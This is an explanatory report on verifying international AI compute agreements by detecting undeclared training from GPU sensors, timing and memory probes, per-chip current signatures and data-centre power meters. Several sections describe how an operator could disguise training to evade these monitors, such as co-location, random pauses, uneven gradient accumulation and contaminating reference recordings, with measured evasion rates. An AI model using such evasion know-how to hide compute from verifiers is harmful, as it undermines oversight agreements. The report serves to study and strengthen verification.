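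Nobody forged any readings in this test. A replayed recording would probably fail the check, because real power would soon diverge from the recording. But a more careful operator could report the chip's true power, which the meter would confirm, and invent the other eight signals to match inference. To prevent this, the verifier would have to ignore everything except power, and so lose the memory and traffic readings that make NVML attractive.

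On a server, the check is also less precise. Kocher and colleagues found that their four-H100 machine, when idle, drew 783 watts more than the total reported for its processors, memory and GPUs. The gap rose to 941 watts when the processors and memory were under heavy load. A verifier who didn't know the processor load would therefore be uncertain by about 158 watts, nearly a quarter of an H100's maximum power. McDaniel and colleagues had better instruments, because their Cray servers have separate sensors outside the chips, accurate to within 5% on one system and 1% on the other. But the operator's own software reads those sensors too, so a verifier could use them to calibrate the chips' readings but not to confirm that the operator is reporting honestly.

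### Timing and memory probes

Monfared and colleagues avoid the counters altogether. In their method, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. This works on unmodified chips, and they tested it on an older T4 and an H100. They designed three kinds of timing puzzle:

- a search for an input that produces a rare hash value, which occupies many cores and a lot of memory
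- a long chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order
- large matrix multiplications, which use the same Tensor Cores as AI models

The matrix puzzle took an average of 2.3 seconds on an otherwise idle H100, 3.0 seconds when the chip was also running a language model with about 1 billion weights, and 4.7 seconds with a model of 72 billion weights. The hash search on the T4 slowed from 19 seconds to 52 when the chip was also running a model with 7 billion weights. Its solution times vary by chance, with a standard deviation about as large as the average, so a verifier would have to time about 25 puzzles to estimate the average to within 20%, which would take about eight minutes on an idle chip.

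The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that depends on scattered parts of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. On the H100 this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect over a network with a 25-millisecond delay. The timing puzzles noticeably slowed the operator's legitimate work and raised power use. The memory probe barely affected either, though it permanently occupies most of the chip's memory.

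Taking up that much memory could be useful to a verifier who wants to restrict a chip as well as monitor it. A GPU with 96 gigabytes would have 36 left. Full training with AdamW needs at least eight bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and two averages, so one chip could train a model with at most 4.5 billion weights. An operator could still divide a larger model among many chips, and the restriction would hurt honest inference just as much.

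These probes can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues tested them only alongside inference, and set no thresholds and reported no false-alarm rates. Their method also accepts answers from any GPU of the same model. In a hall of 10,000 identical H100s, the operator could keep a few idle and use them to answer the puzzles meant for the others, unless the verifier challenged every chip at once.

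## Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

Classifiers do worst on disguises and workloads missing from their training data. A signature check needs no examples of cheating, because it flags any readings that differ from recordings of the declared work. However, the verifier must be able to trust those recordings.

### From "is this training?" to "is this the declared work?"

The recordings that Scher and Thiergart proposed would give a cheating operator a narrower target to imitate. They would also come from the operator's own chips, whereas an ordinary classifier would be trained on data from the verifier's chips and software, which might differ from the operator's.

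They expected most chips under an agreement to run inference on a few popular models, so a short list of recordings might cover much of a data centre. The operator could make the recordings with harmless prompts, without showing inspectors sensitive ones, because a model should draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. But inspectors would have to come back whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature, and nobody knew how finely to define a workload. For example, the same model might need separate recordings for 16 chips and for 128.

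Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier record the declared work's signature by running it on a trusted cluster of similar chips, or that the operator calculate the expected signature from its code and hardware. The verifier would then count the chip-hours whose readings match a workload it has confirmed, and treat the rest as unexplained. This would also help where the verifier has to assume how efficiently the operator runs its declared work. An operator who found a faster method could use the time saved for other work, but the faster method might change the signature enough for the verifier to notice.

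The verifier can make the recordings on its own cluster or on the operator's chips. If it uses its own cluster, it knows what ran during the recording, but the result must also hold for other chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that the cluster's hardware could contain a backdoor. Recording on the operator's chips avoids the need to apply the result to different chips, but the operator controls the software while the verifier records.

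### A detector fitted only to permitted work

Kimpson tested the version that uses the operator's chip. He recorded the supply current of one H200 NVL for 23.4 hours over 62 runs. All the AI work used the same 168-million-weight model, and the declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He developed the method on recordings from earlier days, kept one later day's recordings for testing, and used those from the day after that to set the alarm threshold.

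The detector is an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that measures how unusual something is. Kimpson fitted it to 680 five-second windows of declared work, half of them decode and the rest divided equally between prefill and idle. He described each window by 25 numbers similar to those in Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of windows, picks one of the 25 numbers and a cut-off at random, and divides the sample in two. It then divides each part again in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many cuts to separate from them, while an unusual one takes few. The score is

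s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts over 500 trees and c is the average to expect for a sample of that size. With the standard settings that Kimpson used, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71.

To choose the threshold, Kimpson scored 170 windows of decode and 170 of idle from separate recordings and took the score that 5% of the windows exceeded, which was 0.629. The reference consists of the recordings used for the forest and those used for the threshold.

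For continuous monitoring, the check scores a new five-second window of current measurements every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five in a row fall below it. Neighbouring windows overlap by four seconds, so three flags are weaker confirmation than they would be from windows that don't overlap.

### Five disguises and 188 hidden episodes

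Kimpson disguised training in five ways:

| Disguise | What the operator does | Runs | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Alternates between training and inference | 3 | 510 |
| Co-location | Runs training and inference as two programs on the same chip | 3 | 510 |
| Jitter and padding | Alters the timing of training steps | 5 | 848 |
| Power cap | Lowers the chip's power limit | 2 | 340 |

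The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises, although the forest had no examples of any of them. These windows came from the development recordings, which also supplied the forest's examples of declared work, so the figures may be somewhat better than they would be on recordings from a new day. There were also only 13 runs, including three of co-location, in which training took a quarter, half and three-quarters of the time respectively.

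The test day provides stronger evidence, though only for time-sharing. Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, each lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. Where an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay from its first training step was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on, probably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the check had flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes, so that an alarm that was always on would not be credited with detecting every episode.

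In 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, the monitor raised one false alarm. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, however, and that was when the alarm occurred. The monitor watched declared decode for only 0.475 hours, and it watched no prefill. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in E hours is e^(−λE). That chance falls to 5% when λE is about 3, so half an hour of silence rules out only rates above

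3.0 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour.

This result is consistent with up to 63,000 false alarms an hour for a verifier monitoring 10,000 busy chips. To show with the same confidence that those chips would together cause at most one false alarm a day, the verifier would need 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. That would take 82 years on one GPU but three days on all 10,000 chips, so a pilot in a real data centre could test this quickly.

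The results did not depend much on the settings. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the threshold to let anywhere from 1% to 10% of the calibration windows exceed it, and when he loosened or tightened the alarm rule. But the separation between permitted and hidden work was narrow. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and hidden training scored between 0.66 and 0.71, and the ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high. The hardest case was co-location with neither program pausing, where the lowest score was 0.658. Resampling the calibration recordings moved the threshold as high as 0.641, which left a margin of 0.017.

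A classifier fitted on the same GPU did nearly as well. Kimpson gave it labelled examples of declared work, honest training, non-AI work and every disguise except the one under test. The classifier also caught all 188 episodes and all of the co-located training, and its weakest result was 76% on one jitter run. In the half-hour of declared decode, it raised three false alarms and the signature check raised none, a difference that could easily be chance. The signature check's main advantage is therefore that it needs no labelled examples of training or disguises, and the experiment gives little reason to think it detects more.

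### Loud and silent failure

All these results depend on a complete and honest reference. Kimpson removed workloads from it to see what would happen:

| Recordings behind the forest | Recordings behind the threshold | Co-located training flagged | Hidden episodes | Declared idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | 164 began with an alarm already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
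| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | All 188 missed | No alarms |

When both parts of the reference contained only decode, the monitor flagged an idle chip as a violation almost continuously. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but inspectors soon notice and can record what they left out. They have to check the total time in alarm, not just the number of alarms, because a continuous alarm counts as one. This monitor started only four alarms in more than eight hours of idling.

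Adding idle to the threshold recordings stopped the false alarms, but it also stopped every true one. The forest had no examples of idle, so idle windows scored very high. Because they made up half of the threshold recordings, the 5% rule raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786 to let most of them through, and hidden training then passed too. Kimpson calls this a silent failure, because the monitor raises no alarms on permitted work and looks exactly like one that works well. An inspector could cause it by accident, by filing one recording in the wrong place.

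An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. If the training gets into the forest's examples, the forest treats it as normal. If it gets into the threshold recordings, the threshold rises. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the reference was enough to hide at least some kinds of training. The monitor also flagged declared work less often than before, so a low false-alarm rate can be a sign of sabotage.

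### Obtaining a reference that the verifier can trust

Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work closely parallels the inspection of nuclear warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and aircraft that carry them. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that a limit on total stockpiles would require inspectors to examine individual warheads, whose designs are secret.

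Nuclear inspectors could test an object for attributes, such as whether it contains more than two kilograms of plutonium, much as a classifier looks for the general features of training. Or they could compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a recording of a warhead known to be genuine. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report a broad consensus that templates suit large numbers of identical items, while attributes suit different types of items that share features. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. By the same reasoning, a signature check should suit a hall of identical inference servers better than a research cluster where the work changes every day.

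The most fundamental problem with templates is showing that the reference warhead is genuine. If it were a fake, inspectors would later approve other fakes. One remedy is to select the reference at random from warheads already deployed on missiles, where a state has strong reasons to keep real ones. A verifier of AI work could similarly choose which chips to record, and when, while they serve real users. To contaminate those recordings, the operator would already have to be training on many chips, which would degrade its service to some extent. The parallel is imperfect because a warhead's design stays fixed for years, whereas an update to an operator's serving software could change the chips' signature overnight.

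Kimpson first recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. His own reference runs were ones he knew to be honest, so his experiment didn't test how to arrange this. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the chip is running the code they are reading, and worry about what inspectors would learn from that code. They suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with home, perhaps until any secrets they learn are out of date. Monfared and colleagues' memory probe might supplement inspection, since it would leave little room to train a large model during the recording, though a small training run would still fit.

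The verifier should also spread the recordings over several sessions. The signature of decode seemed stable when the reference included several days. Across five runs on four days, the check flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. But in a rougher test, with a reference taken from about four minutes of a single run, it flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. Idle varied more. With the full reference, the check flagged 9% of idle on the calibration day and 0.1% on the day before. The lack of an anti-alias filter may partly explain the variation.

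Before relying on the monitor, the verifier should test it on declared work that it left out of the reference. This would reveal workloads missing from the reference, unless something else had already raised the threshold. In that case, checking each workload's scores separately would help. In the silent failure above, idle scored far above decode, and a plot of the two would have shown the difference.

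### Positive controls

The surest way to expose a silent monitor is to test it on a known training run and check whether it flags the run. Kimpson calls this a positive control, a term from laboratory science for a sample that should test positive. The working monitor flagged 100% of honest training, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single short training run would have exposed the fault.

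However, honest training is too easy a control to reveal subtler failures. When Kimpson contaminated the threshold recordings with just enough training to hide all of the hardest co-located run, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of honest training, so it would have passed the control and missed the violation. The control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does, for instance by running beside the operator's own inference instead of alone on the chip.

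This brings back some of the work that the signature check was supposed to avoid. The verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training, but it needs some to test the detector, and it can only use disguises that somebody has thought of. It also needs permission to train on the operator's chips. An agreement could allow this in small amounts, with a model that both sides consider harmless, and let the verifier choose the times without warning the people who watch the alarms. Regular controls would also reveal if a monitor had stopped working, for example because a probe had moved.

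### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the current did not match the declared work, not that the chip was training. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, since hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The forest measures only how quickly random cuts separate a window from the recordings, and anything well outside the recordings' range probably separates at about the same speed. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier correctly raised no alarm. The check also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so it can't establish that a model changed.

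Whether any of this counts as a false alarm depends on what the agreement requires operators to declare. If they have to declare only training, an alarm caused by a weather simulation is false and wastes an inspector's time. If they have to declare all work, an undeclared simulation is a breach of procedure, though probably not a serious one. Kimpson favours requiring declarations for all work because anomaly detection is difficult when permitted behaviour is open-ended, and this rule would limit permitted work to what operators have declared.

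He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation without implying that the state has broken its commitments. The operator may have made a mistake or departed from its declaration for a good reason. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report prepared for the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards programme, states that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes, and that the purpose of the resolution process is to determine which ones matter.

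In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors go back to the code after a mismatch. They either find a violation or record the new workload and add it to the permitted signatures. Scher and Thiergart leave open how often inspectors could do this and how much they could see. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, too many for inspectors to read code after each one. Most alarms would need a quicker first check, such as whether the operator had logged a restart or software update at that moment.

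Baker and colleagues' accounting suggests another way to reduce the burden. Inspectors could add up the time in alarm and investigate only when the total could matter. Suppose alarms cover 0.1% of the time on 10,000 chips. That is 240 chip-hours a day, or ten chips running continuously. Ten H100s at peak rate would take more than 30 years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so inspectors could ignore most of these alarms and concentrate on chips where they cluster. This works only if the chips were doing declared work whenever there was no alarm. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might be able to condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its physical signature, and they call for research into whether such spoofing is practical.

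### One small model and three declared workloads

Kimpson's model is tiny by current standards, about a fiftieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it ran on a single GPU. A small model finishes a training step quickly, so a five-second window can contain many steps. In a large run, a step may last longer than the window, and each chip spends some time waiting for others. Scher and Thiergart wanted to record network traffic as well as power on clusters of many chips. A signature that includes traffic would be harder to imitate, but no experiment has tested one against an operator who is trying to hide training.

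None of Kimpson's fixed disguises was designed to copy the declared signature, which the signature check is meant to make difficult. He also did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that was hardest for earlier classifiers to detect, or co-location with training taking less than a quarter of the chip's time. In a hall of 10,000 chips, training for 5% of each chip's time would be enough for a serious violation, and most of the current would then come from genuine declared inference. The margin was 0.017 in the hardest case he tested, so it would be unwise to assume that the check would still work.

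It is also unclear how well the check distinguishes one kind of inference from another. It flagged all prefill when prefill was missing from the reference, but prefill and decode load the chip very differently. Kimpson did not test whether it would detect an operator replacing the declared language model with another. A verifier trying to detect undeclared inference, such as a model generating synthetic training data, would need to know this.

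The time needed to record all the declared work may be the largest obstacle in practice. One forest accepted decode, prefill and idle together, so the verifier does not need a separate detector for each workload, but it does need recordings of all of them. A commercial provider runs many models, with prompts of many lengths and traffic that changes by the minute. If it serves 20 models on three hardware configurations, and ten levels of traffic are enough to represent demand, there are 600 combinations to record. Recording each for 14 minutes, roughly the length of Kimpson's runs, on four different days would take 560 hours of chip time. Inspectors could record many chips at once, and some combinations would probably share a signature, but they would have to repeat part of the work after every significant software update.

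A longer declaration may also make cheating easier. Each workload added to the reference widens the range of current patterns that the forest classifies as normal, and some of those patterns may resemble training more than anything in Kimpson's three workloads does. A separate forest for each declared workload would keep each range narrow, but the operator would have to say which workload is running. It would then have to predict or report its traffic minute by minute, and every wrong prediction could set off an alarm.

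## Detecting a training run from a rack or building meter

Current probes and on-board sensors must measure each chip separately. A few meters on the cables that feed racks or buildings can cover thousands of chips, and an electrician can attach them without opening a server. But these meters miss most of the detail. A practical one might take ten readings a second, too few to catch an optimizer update, and it records only the combined power draw of all the chips.

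The rhythm of training iterations is still visible at a rack or building meter, because chips that compute and communicate in step raise and lower the whole building's load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a large production job on racks of H100s, where most of the variation in power repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, where the power peaks of different racks were only milliseconds apart during synchronous training. Both teams wanted to remove these swings, which can damage the grid, but a verifier would look for them as a sign of training.

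*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) presents a detector for training runs. All the detection rates it reports come from simulated power traces. Companies don't share facility-scale recordings, and nobody has yet published a test of the detector on a real cluster's meter.

### A simulated data centre

The simulated training load follows the model of Ko and Zhu, in which each run has its own cadence and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. The length of a step also varies at random, typically by about 10%. Ko and Zhu could not check the model against a facility's own data, but they report that its output resembles published traces and that researchers at Amazon and Meta found it consistent with their experience.

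Random variation from step to step blurs the cadence but leaves its average unchanged. Real runs also slow down for longer periods, for instance when a chip overheats. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore let the cadence drift. If g(i) is the cadence at step i relative to its starting value, then

g(i) − 1 = 0.98 × (g(i−1) − 1) + ε(i),

where ε(i) is a small random disturbance. Each step keeps 98% of the previous deviation, so a slowdown fades over roughly 50 steps.

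One large job gets 90% of the simulated building's computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The large job is inference in the permitted case and training in the prohibited one. Both cases include the small runs, so the detector has to determine whether the large job is training. The 90% share is Ko and Zhu's educated guess about future data centres, based partly on conversations with developers.

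Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham built one. It consists of a constant base load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz for decode, and short pulses for prefill. They deliberately made it noisy by treating the whole inference load as one system, although the fluctuations of many separate servers would partly cancel. As a result, the simulated inference puts more power into the searched frequencies than training does, but without a narrow peak. They did not check the model against recorded inference. The added noise probably makes their test harder than detecting training in practice, but the lack of any regular rhythm in the simulated inference may make it easier.

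The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second and adds a small random error. Equipment that draws constant power does not affect detection, because the detector uses only variation in power. The standard setup assumes that the power supplies pass every swing on to the meter unchanged.

### Following a frequency that wanders

The usual way to find a rhythm is to compute the spectrum of the whole recording and look for a tall peak. If the cadence moves from 0.9 to 1.1 Hz during the recording, its power spreads over the frequencies in between and the peak shrinks. The detector instead uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a tone whose frequency changes. The core of the method is the Viterbi algorithm, which efficiently finds the best path through a series of steps.

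The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the power in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and gives every bin a score,

L = ln(power in the bin / median power of all the bins).

A bin with the median power scores 0, and one with 20 times the median scores about 3. The tracker then looks for the path with the highest total score. A path has one bin per frame and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.

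A small example with invented scores has four frames and three bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

The best path that stays at one frequency is at 0.9375 Hz and scores 6.1, but it matches the cadence in only two of the four frames. The tracker can instead start at 0.8750 Hz and move up one bin after the first frame and another after the third. This path scores 3.0 + 2.8 + 2.6 + 3.1 = 11.5, minus 2 for the two moves, which leaves 9.5, or about 2.4 per frame.

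The algorithm finds this path without trying all 81 possibilities. For each bin in the second frame, it keeps only the highest-scoring path to it. Reaching 0.9375 Hz from 0.8750 Hz scores 3.0 − 1 + 2.8 = 4.8 points. Staying at 0.9375 Hz scores 3.2, and coming down from 1.0000 Hz scores 1.6. All three paths can continue in the same ways, so the lower two can never overtake the first, and the algorithm drops them. It does the same for every bin in every later frame, then takes the highest total. A real window allows about 10⁴⁹ paths, but this procedure needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

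The penalty for moving keeps the tracker from following noise. If a bright bin appeared ten bins away for a single frame, the path would lose 20 points going there and back, much more than it could gain. Even a recording of pure inference has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold for the path's score. In the simulations, the best path averaged more than about 0.91 points per frame in 1% of permitted windows.

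With that threshold, the tracker detected every window of undisguised training when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, which is more drift than most runs are likely to have. A fixed-frequency test that looks for one tall peak did nearly as well without drift, at 98%, but fell to 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which needs the cadence to stay regular throughout the recording, never detected more than 3%.

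Kimpson, Baker and Graham also calculated how well an idealised test would do if given the average spectrum of each kind of load. That test caught every window, so the tracker was close to the best possible result on this simulated data.

A 1% false-alarm rate is much more manageable for a building meter than for sensors on individual chips. One building meter produces 288 five-minute windows a day, which means about three false alarms. Sensors on 10,000 chips, each checking every five seconds, would produce millions a day. The 1% is a rough figure because the researchers scored only 200 windows of each kind and allowed two false alarms. With so few windows, the true rate could be above 3%.

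### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. At one every two seconds, the tracker did no better than chance.

Long averages fail because they cover a whole cycle of the load. If a meter averages over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second shrinks to

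|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its true size. For a 1 Hz cadence, half a second of averaging leaves 64% of the swing and one second leaves nothing. In the simulations, averaging over one second cut detection to 32% even when the meter reported 20 times a second.

Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter has no anti-alias filter. Without one, a 1.3 Hz cadence appears at a false frequency of 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can still detect it. A meter with a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. That is still a modest rate, but equipment already in data centres may not reach it. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and Ardestani and colleagues log the results only every few seconds.

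Readings from electricity companies are far less frequent. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analysed half-hourly readings from 96 data-centre sites in south-east England, from the beginning of 2023 to April 2026. Half-hourly averages can't show a pattern that repeats every second, but they do show new equipment coming into use. From November 2025 the readings for the largest sites became higher and more variable, which Computer Weekly attributes to the first British clusters of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and to the training of large models on them.

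The magazine inferred the link to training, and a busy inference service could produce a similar plateau. The figures are also shares of the capacity each site has booked, so they can fall when a site books more power. They can rise when a heatwave increases the power used for cooling. A verifier could use such data to spot an undeclared large data centre, or one that is busier than its owner claims, but would need a faster meter to learn anything about the kind of work.

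Very large training runs could pose the opposite problem, because a run with six-second steps has a cadence below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The verifier can extend the band downwards only by using longer frames. To see as many cycles at 0.1 Hz as a 16-second frame shows at 1 Hz, a frame would have to last 160 seconds, and a five-minute window would fit only two overlapping frames. Watching for an hour would solve this, which is feasible because large runs last for weeks. The simulations did not include cadences this slow.

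### Eight disguises

An operator who knows how the tracker works can try to disrupt the rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated eight methods, at 46 settings in total. The table shows the largest share of five-minute windows that each method hid from the tracker.

| Disguise | What the operator does | Windows hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Period jitter | Adds random pauses between steps | Up to 24% |
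| Cadence drift | Gradually speeds up and slows down | Up to 3% |
| Work variation | Changes how much data each step processes | 55%, or 73% in a later version |
| Phase slip | Shifts the boundaries between steps | None |
| Relocation | Moves the cadence towards the edge of the band | None |
| Harmonic smoothing | Makes power rise and fall gradually | None |
| Shape filling | Draws extra power while the chips communicate | None |
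| Dilution | Gives the large run a smaller share of the load | None |

Fixed-frequency tests did much worse. Varying the work per step hid 88% of windows from them without slowing the computation. Random pauses hid as many but made training take 2.6 times as long.

The dilution results offer limited reassurance because they don't cover what a violator would more plausibly do, which is train on a small part of the building while the rest serves users. The simulation cut the large run's share to as little as 20%, but gave the rest to other training and fine-tuning runs rather than inference. In a separate test with unrelated work on the same meter, training still made up half of the load.

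Rough arithmetic suggests that a smaller run could still be visible. If 500 of 10,000 chips train together and the power of each varies in step by 200 watts, their combined power swings by 100 kilowatts. That is about five times the typical variation in the combined power of the other 9,500 chips, assuming that they run inference and each varies by 200 watts independently. The simulations did not test this assumption.

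Shape filling raises a similar doubt. At its strongest setting it filled the dip completely, which should leave no cadence to detect. If the tracker still caught every run at that setting, it was probably responding to something else, perhaps the model's small differences in power level from one step to the next or the rhythms of the small background runs. Neither would necessarily reveal a flattened training run in a real building.

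Work variation, which relies on gradient accumulation, is the only disguise that seriously weakened the tracker. An honest run in the simulation always processes eight small batches before each update. The disguised run draws a new number for each update, so its step lengths vary too widely for the tracker to follow. In the strongest setting of the original version, the run averages 25 small batches per update, and about one step in ten uses 64 or more. That setting hid 55% of windows. The later version, which keeps the average at eight, hid 73%.

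Neither version leaves the chips idle, so they process as much data per hour as before. But the model learns less from it, because larger batches bring diminishing returns. A common approximation puts the progress from one update at

B / (B + N),

where B is the batch size and N, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradient varies from one piece of data to another. In the researchers' test runs, N was about 14 small batches. An update on 8 of them then achieves 36% of the maximum possible progress, and an update on 64 achieves 82%. The larger update uses eight times as much data for only 2.3 times the progress.

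To measure the total overhead, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens using a single A100. The original version needed 267% more compute than honest training to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The later version needed 93% more, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for both it and honest training. At 93%, a run that would occupy 10,000 chips for three months would need 19,300 chips or nearly six months. This is far more than the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a state might accept.

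It is uncertain whether uneven batches would waste as much for a frontier model, which has thousands of times as many weights. According to the formula, they waste little if an operator's normal batches are much smaller than N, because progress then grows almost in proportion to batch size. But large runs usually need large batches to keep all their chips busy, so using smaller ones may leave some chips idle.

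A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated 200 full days of training for each version of work variation and combined the results of successive windows. For each window they found p, the share of 5,000 permitted windows that scored at least as high, and turned it into a factor,

1 / (2√p).

A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 contributes 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as they come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows more extreme than all 5,000 permitted ones contribute about 35 each, so together they are enough to raise an alarm if they come at the start. Permitted work raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated days, close to the intended rate of 0.1%.

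Under the original version, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Under the later version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 26 runs it still missed, the evidence did not grow on average, so running the test longer probably would not catch them.

The 87% is an average over runs with randomly chosen cadences, and a careful operator would not choose at random. The later version worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, where the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows. About 80 of the 200 runs would fall in that range. If all 26 runs that escaped detection were among them, an operator who stayed in that range would have roughly a one-in-three chance of going undetected for the day.

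A better detector might recover some of this. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of following only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% of windows for the original version and from 28% to 36% for the later one.

### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a rhythm, and other kinds of work may have one too. The researchers tested this with five simulated loads that train nothing:

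- a full training loop that discards each update
- a program that computes gradients but never uses them
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- a power controller that keeps switching between two levels
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

They replaced the tracker with three more elaborate classifiers, all of which had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. Each labelled at least 97% of the windows from every one of these loads as training.

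A better classifier or a faster building meter would not solve this, because no analysis can tell apart two programs that draw power in the same way at every moment. An operator trying to hide real training has no reason to run a fake training loop, so innocent workloads that resemble training are the more worrying cases. The researchers made several of the simulated loads by slightly modifying their training model, so the test shows what would happen if such loads existed but does not measure how common they are.

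At least one other source of regular power swings exists on a small scale. In tests on a real A100, the card's own power management produced a rhythm at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the work varied. This may matter little in a large facility, because the controllers of separate cards should not stay in sync. Prefill-only servers and bulk inference on a fixed list of prompts are more serious concerns, because both repeat similar steps under constant load. The 1% false-alarm rate covers neither, so a verifier would have to measure both before relying on that rate.

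Astronomers searching for gravitational waves keep a list of frequencies at which their instruments are known to produce false signals. A verifier could keep a similar list for each building, but an operator who knew the list could hide a training run by moving its cadence to a listed frequency. If an agreement allows small training runs, the verifier also has to work out which run produced a given cadence.

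Conversely, the detector may miss asynchronous training. The same three classifiers caught between 47% and 100% of the windows in a simulated asynchronous run. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore less synchronous training for the sake of the grid, which would also make training harder to detect.

### Smoothing the load for the grid

Operators have good reasons to flatten their power draw even when they aren't hiding a training run. According to NVIDIA, power stations can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings are also dangerous because they can make turbine shafts and long transmission lines vibrate at their natural frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a grid requirement that limits swings between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The tracker's entire search band lies inside that range, so an operator who complied would also weaken the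 evidence of training.

Demand response, in which a data centre uses less power when the grid is short, is the least troublesome measure. Adshead's *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* describes a trial with 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs near London in December 2025. Over five days, the operator responded to more than 200 simulated grid requests, cutting power by up to 40%. In one test, it cut power by 30% in 30 seconds.

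These changes are much slower than a training step. If the operator slows a run, the cadence changes but does not disappear. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 Hz over 30 seconds, for example, is about 7 millihertz per second, just within the tracker's limit of about 8. If the operator pauses the run, the signal stops until the run resumes. If the operator moves the work elsewhere, the verifier needs a meter there too. The trial tested flexibility, not detection, so these are only inferences from the tracker's design.

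The chips can also limit the swings. On a GB200, the operator can limit how fast power rises and falls, and set a minimum power level that the chip maintains even when its real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power, the highest the GB200 allows, on their recording from the H100 racks and found that it increased total energy use by 10.5%. Because the GB200's power can also briefly exceed its rating by at least 10%, it can still swing by 20% of rated power, or 20 megawatts for a 100-megawatt job.

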